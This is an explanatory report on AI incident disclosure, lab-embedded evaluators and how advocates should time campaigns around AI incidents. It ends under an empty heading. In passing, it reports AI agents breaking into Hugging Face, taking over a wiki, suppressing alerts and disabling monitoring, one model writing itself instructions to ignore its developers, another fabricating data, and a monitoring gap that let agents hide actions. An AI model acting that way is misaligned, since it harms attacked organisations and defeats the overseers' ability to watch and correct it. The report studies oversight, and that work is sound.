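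An episode in Germany fell into the same gap. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki site. OpenAI knew but did not tell the public, and Reuters broke the story in early September. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Fortune reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. The Next Web pointed out that a disused wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories.

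A lab that doesn't search its logs also has nothing to report. ASRS avoids this problem by rewarding people for reporting. The AI laws could avoid it by requiring labs to search their test records at regular intervals and report how many they examined.

### Illinois and the problem of who pays the auditor

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can find a weakness before anything goes wrong, whereas a reporting duty applies only after a lab has noticed an event. Knowing that someone will check regularly also gives managers a reason to keep up safeguards in a year without incidents. An audit can pick up near-misses only if the auditor reads test logs and talks to staff, rather than just comparing the lab's policies with the law.

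A lab can't drop an audit that state law requires, but it may still influence the result if it chooses and pays the auditor. Finance has the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it approved until the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI auditing is much younger and has no settled standard for judging whether a sandbox or a monitoring system is good enough. Auditors also need to see confidential material, so the public will have to rely heavily on their independence.

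### OpenAI's six- and twelve-day targets

After the story about the German wiki, OpenAI promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. It published them on 16 September, along with six previously undisclosed cases. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could report several cases together.

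Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety and alignment staff then place the case on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
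- It allows 12 business days for cases that need a minor investigation.
- Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, go on a slower track.

The slower track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on this track. The events that outsiders most need to hear about therefore have no deadline for publication. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

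Six business days is at least eight calendar days, and 12 is at least 16. The total delay could be longer if OpenAI starts counting only after staff have sorted a case, because the time they spend noticing and discussing it would not count towards the target. One of the first six cases dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it.

This scheme covers near-misses much better than the laws do. In one case, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model could not find the earnings data it needed and made some up. Neither would probably qualify as a serious incident under the EU code, but knowing about either could help another lab recognise the same behaviour in its own models.

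OpenAI pays for the scheme and can end it at any time. Its senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership but not to anyone outside the company. OpenAI could make the scheme easier to check by publishing how many cases staff flag each quarter and how many end up on each track. If staff flagged 200 cases and OpenAI published three, outsiders would know to ask about the rest.

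OpenAI continued to make disclosures after the first six reports. In early October it disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But newspapers were covering OpenAI's agents almost every week that autumn, so the scheme has not yet been tested in a year with little press coverage.

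### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can find weaknesses that a lab has missed and so would not report. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, separately from their investigation of the attack. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

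The public learned little from this pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded evaluation. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise.

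| Evaluator | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave | How good OpenAI's alignment tests after training are | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
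| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Unwanted behaviour that develops during training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has agreed the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because it is technically difficult to provide, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find this hard to enforce because it can't judge the importance of data it has never seen.

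Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that appears with them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) noted that this could make it difficult for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Before publishing something it learned from a conversation with an employee, Apollo must establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm and explain how any redactions affect its findings. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot, because readers will at least know where something is missing.

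Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw that agents were using a message board, but its leaders did not understand what this meant. An evaluator would probably find a failure like that sooner in staff messages than in a training log, though a company has good reasons to be careful with internal messages, which contain personal matters and trade secrets.

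The agreements cover some near-misses. Apollo will examine whether models have tried, even unsuccessfully, to subvert controls during internal use, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example. He adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a check that would include how long staff take to stop a run after an alert.

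Evaluators differ in their financial ties to labs. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, only access to models and free use of them. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but helping a lab fix its training is a different job from telling the public whether the lab is safe.

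OpenAI can end the arrangement by not renewing it. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and the two organizations intend to hold a second of about eight weeks in early 2027 but have not yet committed to it. Short terms are sensible in a pilot, but they mean that OpenAI will have to choose to continue when the Hugging Face attack may no longer be in the news. The company linked the evaluations to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but that accord is also voluntary.

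### Candour and liability

Disclosing a safety problem may put an AI lab at more risk than keeping quiet, whereas pilots who report honest mistakes to NASA are safer from punishment than those who don't. Broadband Breakfast reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's technical and independent reports as evidence that it had been open.

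In July, Anthropic voluntarily searched its old test runs and found intrusions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. A lab that expects its findings to be quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to search less thoroughly or write less down, so there is a good case for giving labs some protection. US aviation law partly deals with this problem by barring people who sue for damages after a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, although they can use facts that its investigators collected.

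The case against protecting labs' disclosures from use in court is that labs have not been reliably candid. According to The Business Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that other labs have also disclosed incidents weeks or months late. If publishing a fact made it unusable in court, a lab could protect itself by publishing its worst failures. The threat of a lawsuit also gives labs a reason to prevent intrusions, and an organisation that an AI agent has attacked may need to sue to recover its losses.

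The limits of ASRS suggest a reasonable compromise for AI. ASRS protects individual workers who report unintentional mistakes, but it excludes accidents and gives airlines no immunity. A similar rule for AI would not protect OpenAI from claims over the harm that the attack did to Hugging Face, but it could protect the employee who reported that a test should have stopped on 27 June. Lawmakers could go further than ASRS and bar regulators from fining a lab over a near-miss that harmed nobody, if the lab reported it promptly and fixed the cause.

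Lab employees have less protection than pilots do. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but an ordinary sandbox failure may not be serious enough to qualify. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more reluctant to answer an evaluator's questions.

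An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would take reports directly from lab staff and have no power to punish anyone. But it could not rely on anonymity as much as ASRS does. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, repair and direct aircraft in the United States, so a report without names rarely identifies its author. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone in the industry could guess which lab had lost track of 1,200 agents. Staff would need legal protection that applies even after their employer identifies them.

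## Should advocates wait for an incident, and how should they prepare for one?

Most rules that AI safety advocates want, including legal protection for lab staff who report near-misses, require legislation. Legislatures act more readily after a shock, so some campaigners would rather save their effort for an incident. But an incident may come too late, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. It is probably better to campaign now and have a proposal ready for the next incident. Advocates still disagree about how to divide their time between campaigning and preparing, and about how much credibility to risk on small incidents.

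### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of such moments from interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. His 1984 book described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently of one another. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise them:

- The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. Statistics, reports on existing programmes and sudden events can all push an issue forward.
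- The policy stream contains proposals that experts, officials and campaigners have already worked out.
- The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and what elected officials believe the public wants.

A policy window opens when someone can join a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political support. After an AI agent escapes a sandbox, for example, a bill on incident reporting has a good chance of passing if somebody has already drafted it and the governing party is willing to pass it. Without both, the escape may lead only to brief news coverage and a hearing.

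Advocates usually need to have a proposal ready before the problem attracts attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, and that most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone can use them. Successful campaigners, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

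Policy windows can open without a disaster. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, also lists a change of government, a shift in the national mood and a new way of defining a problem. Some of these openings are predictable, since a campaign knows the date of the next election but not when an AI agent will next break into a company.

Windows are rare partly because a small group often controls an issue. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a "policy monopoly", an idea the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993. Those who hold one control how others define the issue and who gets a say in decisions, so policy can stay the same for decades. Campaigners can weaken a monopoly before any incident occurs. Baumgartner and Jones found that the closed group that had promoted nuclear power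 in the United States had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the growth of nuclear power there.

### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon called a crisis that pushes a problem up the agenda a focusing event. In 1997 another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. As DeLeo and colleagues report, his definition covers an event that:

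- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- concentrates the harm on a particular place or community;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the definition fairly well. It was sudden, hit one company and suggested that worse could follow, and OpenAI announced its agents' role the day after discovering it. The intrusion into the Australian health portal fits less well, because nobody outside OpenAI heard of it for 84 days. Late disclosure can therefore weaken an incident's political effect as well as delay help for the victims.

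According to DeLeo and colleagues, windows tend to open as people accumulate experience of a problem, including from events in neighbouring jurisdictions, rather than after a single event. Kingdon noticed that every transport expert who mentioned air accidents to him did so in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago a few months later. Two crashes so close together look like a trend rather than a fluke. If this also holds for AI, the run of disclosures between July and September 2026 gave advocates a better opening than the Hugging Face attack would have alone.

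Slow crises work differently from sudden incidents. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and its harms spread over many months and places. Much of what worries AI safety advocates is also gradual. A model slightly more capable than the last gives nobody a reason to be alarmed at the time, even if five years of such steps add up to something dangerous.

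### Attention does not guarantee learning

Birkland originally expected focusing events to teach policymakers what had gone wrong, but he later became more doubtful. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), an unfinished conference paper, he argues that an event guarantees neither new policy nor learning, and that people use it to support whatever they already wanted.

Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Conservative politicians had wanted many of its provisions for years, and advocates of any cause can take encouragement from how much a prepared group achieved. But the law passed before anyone had established why the hijackers succeeded. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the main laws were already in force.

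The mass shooting at Columbine High School in 1999 shows a different limit. Politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, parents and a lack of community programmes. Congress mostly responded with tougher penalties and money for school security, because it could pass those. It had little power over how schools were run, the constitution protected popular entertainment, and the gun lobby was strong. A well-argued proposal with public attention can still fail because advocates ask the wrong institution to act.

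People may also see the same event as a success. Three Mile Island did no visible damage outside the plant, and defenders of nuclear power argued that the plant's layers of protection had worked. An AI lab can make the same argument after a contained escape, and near-miss research suggests that many people will believe it.

DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is weak evidence of learning, because many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programmes. Some laws do much more, such as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills. Congress passed it after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock.

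Opponents of change have an easier task after an event than advocates do. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that groups often fight over whether an event should widen the debate. In his later paper, he notes that defenders of existing policy can wait for attention to fade. These findings come mostly from disasters in the United States, in fields where disasters are common. AI has far fewer past events to study and changes faster than oil tankers or school security.

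### How long public attention lasts

The economist Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described how public attention to a problem typically rises and falls. Cahn and a later test of the theory, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), both set out his five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem but the public pays little attention.
2. An event alarms people, who are also enthusiastic about solving it.
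3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that attention usually fades while the problem is still largely unsolved. For AI, the third stage of his cycle, when people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem, could come quickly. People can easily support safer AI in the week after an attack, but this gets harder once a lab says that the rules would delay a product or help a foreign rival.

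The 1985 test found that governments set up and changed organisations most often during or just after the peak of public concern. This supports the advice to prepare early, although an organisation created in a hurry may be weak.

Public support can also outlast public attention. After a while, few Americans named environmental problems, Downs's own example, when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems. But support for environmental protection lasted, according to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*. Advocates who return to a subject after the headlines fade may find that people still agree with them but no longer consider it urgent.

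Birkland is more optimistic than Downs about an event's lasting effects, because a law or agency created in response can keep operating after the public loses interest. A campaign with only a few weeks of attention should therefore prefer a modest rule that someone will keep enforcing to a grand declaration that depends on continued interest.

### The disagreement about warning shots

Many AI safety advocates have hoped that a warning shot would make governments much easier to persuade. They reason that governments rarely regulate abstract risks, and the risk from future AI sounds abstract. After a real incident, advocates can ask for a response to something that has happened, which requires much less trust in predictions. On this view, the most useful work before an incident is to prepare proposals and build contacts.

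Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers it callous for advocates to hope for a disaster they are supposed to prevent, and thinks the hope distracts them from that work. She also doubts that a disaster would help, because she thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean.

To illustrate this, she imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some don't believe the investigators, and others start arguing about end-of-life care. The next case shocks people less because they have heard of one before.

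Real investigators might do better, since thousands of deaths would attract far more scrutiny than one hospital's software fault. But the confusion is realistic. After the attack on Hugging Face, identifying whose agents were responsible took days, and outside investigators didn't challenge the first reports of the agents' motive until weeks later. The research on near-misses also supports Elmore's view that an event's effect depends on how people interpret it.

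ChatGPT was Elmore's warning shot. She already knew the arguments about whether machines could learn language, so its conversations convinced her that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job and started PauseAI US within months. Prior knowledge can prepare someone to react, as it did for her, but many people with similar knowledge saw ChatGPT and did not change what they were doing. She concludes that advocates should teach a general understanding of AI risk rather than one scenario, because people treat a scenario as a prediction and may not recognise a danger that looks different.

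Other advocates replied that one can prepare for an opportunity to change policy without hoping for a disaster. For example, ChatGPT's release harmed few people at first, yet governments soon began to discuss AI safety much more seriously. These advocates would keep finished proposals ready, build relationships with officials before asking them for anything, and avoid claims that would reduce their influence today.

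Elmore accepted these suggestions and saw no conflict with her argument, as long as somebody also does the slow work of persuading the public. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. An extra month is best spent on drafting if officials already want to act but lack a workable bill, and on persuasion if a good bill exists but voters don't care.

The two kinds of work also conflict. An advocate who avoids alarming language to keep an official's trust does less to prepare the public, and one who speaks bluntly at a protest may not get a meeting with that official. A movement can manage this by having different groups do each job, but it is much harder for one organisation to do both.

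### When warnings led to international agreements

Advocates of an AI treaty often cite Chernobyl, which led to two binding international conventions within five months, but other well-known cases are less encouraging.

| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No new treaty | The harm stayed in one country, which could fix its own rules |
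| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists had warned since 1974, the UN had prepared a framework, and industry had substitutes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on early notification and assistance, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and both Cold War blocs belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | International nuclear bodies and conventions already existed |
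| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No new binding agreement | Experts called for better preparation, but governments did not commit to it |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | A pandemic agreement, 2025 | Talks took over three years, the US stayed out, and countries disputed the origin of the virus |

In the two quick successes, much of the necessary work was done before the incident. The IAEA had spent decades assembling experts whom rival governments trusted, so negotiators could use the agency immediately after Chernobyl. Without it, they would have had to agree on who should host the talks while the Soviet Union was still minimising the accident. Governments had already discussed ozone depletion for years when the ozone hole alarmed them, and the chemical company DuPont stopped opposing regulation when it saw a market for substitutes.

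AI has few of these advantages. No international body has both technical knowledge of frontier models and the trust of rival governments, and it can be hard to tell whether a model, its operator or an attacker caused an incident. The largest labs also have no safer product, like DuPont's substitute, that would make them want strict rules.

Six famous cases can't show how often warnings succeed. They probably make success look too common, because few people remember the warnings that led to nothing. Chernobyl is a poor example of a warning shot, since it was a catastrophe. A smaller event can still help later. Three Mile Island led US utilities to found INPO, which became a model for an international association of nuclear operators formed after Chernobyl.

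### Will a clear warning come in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), doubt that anyone should count on a clear warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people could then conclude that the danger was weak or misused AI and that the remedy was better AI.

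Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Labs might respond that the world urgently needs AI to defend against pandemics. Investigators might also never prove that AI had helped, just as scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a possible laboratory leak of the virus did not lead the world to ban the riskiest virus research.

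Cyberattacks would be easier to connect with AI, but they might also increase demand for it, because a company that has just lost its data to an AI agent may want to buy a defensive one. The political effect would probably depend on how much the attack disrupted daily life. The ransomware attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 never reached the systems that controlled its pipeline, but motorists queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more technically sophisticated but drew far less public attention abroad.

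A warning can also speed up the activity that advocates want to slow. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States greatly increased its spending on science and entered a space race. If an AI incident made a rival country's models look powerful, governments could react the same way.

The supplement describes the response to earlier signs of misbehaviour as a "collective shrug". That was fair when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it in August 2025, but it no longer fits the labs, which stopped training runs and moved staff to safety work in 2026. The phrase may still apply to the larger question of whether to keep building more capable models, because the labs continued to do so after repairing their tests and safeguards.

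Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that labs can't learn from failures as NASA did after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, because nobody understands an AI model the way engineers understand a spacecraft. This is partly right, because OpenAI could not point to a faulty part inside the model and replace it after the July attack, but it did find causes of the attack in its tests and training.

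There is a reasonable case for expecting more warnings before a catastrophe. Labs replace their models often, so a model that acts to preserve its goals might do so before it is ready. Models' abilities are also uneven, and a system that is excellent at hacking may get something simple wrong. The July agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that did not exist. But early failures help only if people draw the right conclusion from them and have enough time to act on it.

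Some sceptics would need an enormous shock to change their minds. When Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics said that an escalating series of incidents that ended up killing 100,000 people or doing over $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. People are not very good at predicting how they will feel after a disaster, so the real change could be larger. Still, their answer suggests that advocates should not rely on one event to persuade committed sceptics.

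### The risk of crying wolf

An advocate who calls every minor incident a warning of catastrophe may have less influence when a serious incident happens. Birkland suggests that events can also attract less attention if they become frequent, even when every report is accurate. By autumn 2026, some readers had probably stopped noticing the frequent reports about OpenAI's agents.

How much a failed campaign hurts the campaigners depends a great deal on what they said. If they predicted a disaster within a year and none came, their opponents will quote the prediction for a long time. If they said that an agent had left its sandbox and that the law should require labs to report this, their statement remains true even if the bill fails. A legislator who rejected the bill then has little reason to distrust them next time.

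Even a failed campaign can help, because it may leave behind a drafted bill, a list of supporters and a few officials who understand the issue. This fits the finding that policy windows tend to open after people have accumulated experience of a problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a campaign group wants a particular law and has to choose how to respond to a minor incident. All the numbers here are invented:

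- A campaign on the minor incident has a 5% chance of success.
- There is a 30% chance that a major incident follows.
- A campaign after a major incident succeeds 40% of the time if the group has prepared proposals and 15% of the time if it has not.
- If the early campaign fails, people trust the group less, and its later chance of success falls by a tenth, to 36% or 13.5%.

A group that acts early and prepares wins immediately 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, it needs a major incident and then a successful second campaign to win.

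| Strategy | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Act early and prepare | 5% + (95% × 30% × 36%) | 15.3% |
| Wait and prepare | 30% × 40% | 12% |
| Act early without preparing | 5% + (95% × 30% × 13.5%) | 8.8% |
| Wait without preparing | 30% × 15% | 4.5% |

Preparation adds about six and a half percentage points for a group that acts early, which is more than the roughly three points that acting early adds for a group that prepares. If these numbers are roughly right, a group without the staff to do both should prepare first.

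For a prepared group, waiting is the better choice only if a failed early campaign would lower its chance of winning after a major incident from 40% to below about 25%, a relative drop of more than about 39%. That would be a large drop after one failed campaign, though perhaps not after a public prediction that proved badly wrong. The same threshold applies if the early campaign lowers the later chance by using up time the group needed to prepare.

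The result is more sensitive to the chance of early success. With a penalty of a tenth, waiting is better if the early campaign has less than about a 1.3% chance of success. A group should therefore ignore incidents that give it almost no chance of changing anything, even if they make headlines.

The model also favours constant campaigning, but it assumes that each attempt is independent. In the model, three campaigns on three minor incidents would raise the total to about 22%, even if each failure reduced the later chance of success by another tenth. But a legislature that rejected a bill in March for lack of votes will probably reject it again in June.

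The model makes waiting look better than it is. Its most serious omission is the harm from the major incident. In the model, a law passed after thousands of deaths is worth as much as one passed before them, although the earlier law might have prevented the deaths. The model also assumes that people survive the major incident and still have time to act, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Other factors the model leaves out could favour waiting. An early success might produce a weak law, which would make a stronger one harder to pass because politicians could say they had dealt with the problem. The model also leaves out opponents. A lab that sees an early campaign has time to prepare its own bill for the next incident.

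### What to prepare

The Columbine case suggests first identifying the institution that would have to act. A state legislature can require labs to report incidents, but it can't negotiate with China. Advocates might prepare a small amendment for a near-miss and a full bill for an attack that causes serious harm, each with a sponsor who has already read it.

Advocates also need an explanation ready, because the first plausible account of an event can be hard to displace. Some recommend deciding in advance who will speak to the press and brief officials during the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. But early accounts are often wrong. An advocate who had confidently explained the July agents' motives in the first few days would probably have had to correct that explanation in August. Advocates are safer starting with what is known, such as that agents left a test environment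 and nobody stopped them for days, and leaving the cause to investigators.

When advocates explain an incident, they should link it to a wider problem, since a lab will often have good reasons to describe it as one badly configured test. They should also answer the argument that the incident is a reason to develop defensive AI faster. Engineers who don't work for a campaign may be more convincing on both points, but only if someone has asked for their help before the incident happens.

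When change is gradual, a clear threshold can make up for the lack of a sudden event. In experiments on climate change, people thought the problem was bigger when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a curve of rising temperatures. An equivalent for AI might be whether a model can complete a particular attack without help. The answer is either yes or no, so journalists can report it on the day it changes.

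Advocates can also ask officials and lab leaders to say now what would change their minds. Amodei, for instance, had written that much stronger regulation might become justified if evidence of imminent, concrete danger grew stronger, and in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. A more specific commitment would be harder to postpone. An official who agrees in advance that mandatory audits would be justified if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems could still back out, but would have to explain what had changed.

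## How have campaigns timed and coordinated their efforts since 2023?

AI safety campaigners have usually published their appeals within weeks of a product launch, a series of resignations or an incident, while the bills they backed followed the legislative calendar. Until 2026, most of the organisers worked outside the labs or had recently left one. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing labs signed the same request to the US government. The timing probably helped, but Anthropic had called for a way to slow AI development weeks before the attack.

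### Two statements in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. According to Dawn, more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who later founded xAI. No lab stopped, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued.

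The institute made mistakes in its hurry. Its first list of signatories included people who had not signed, according to *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought such warnings help AI companies by making them seem more powerful than they are. The institute also called for a pause that outsiders could verify, when nobody had a way to verify one.

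The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, prepared more carefully. Before it launched its statement on 30 May, it built a system to check signers' email addresses and set a minimum standard for whose names it would publish. The statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It requested no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

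Five months later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The statement made extinction a respectable subject for ministers, but it was not the only influence, since the British prime minister had met the same three lab heads six days before it appeared. Its vagueness was also a drawback, because lab leaders could sign it and carry on as before, whereas signing the pause letter would have committed them to stopping.

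### The right to warn

The next open letter came after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* reports that on 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted labs to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

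Before the letter came out, OpenAI had already dropped a clause in its exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Journalists had revealed the clause in May. The letter broadened the issue from one company's contracts to a request that applied to every lab. California lawmakers took up part of that request 15 months later with SB 53, which protects some staff who report catastrophic risks.

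Resignations continued without a joint letter. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and that he called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble". One person's departure rarely holds public attention for long, but somebody who leaves a lab is free to organise. Adler later helped lead one of the two nonprofits behind the 2026 letter.

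### SB 1047 and SB 53

The campaign for SB 1047 had no incident to cite. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024, backed by Encode, a youth-led campaign group, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

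OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2024, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, more than 100 current and former lab employees urged him to do so. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

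Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the subject, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, without the old bill's liability for catastrophes or its shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Some people campaigned for both bills. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had previously worked for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Nathan Calvin* calls him a central figure behind SB 53.

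In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had settled for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see dangers coming but not the form they would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Most policymakers also saw AI as an ordinary consumer product. Advocates therefore asked for measures that would provide information and speed up a later response. This account is reasonable, but it comes from a company that would have had to comply with the stricter bill.

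SB 53 is the clearest campaign success since 2023. It was redrafted from a defeated bill over a year, with a known deadline, which fits the theory that a failed campaign can produce useful material for a later one.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new, stronger statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. No particular incident prompted the statement, although several labs had by then named superintelligence as their goal. More than 100,000 people signed it, but no head of a leading lab did, and no government imposed the ban.

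The institute was also building a coalition well beyond technology. Dawn describes a later group of signatories that included the American Federation of Teachers, the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative media figure Steve Bannon. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from an outside coalition, cites polling in which 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would base their vote on the issue.

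### Anthropic's calls in June 2026

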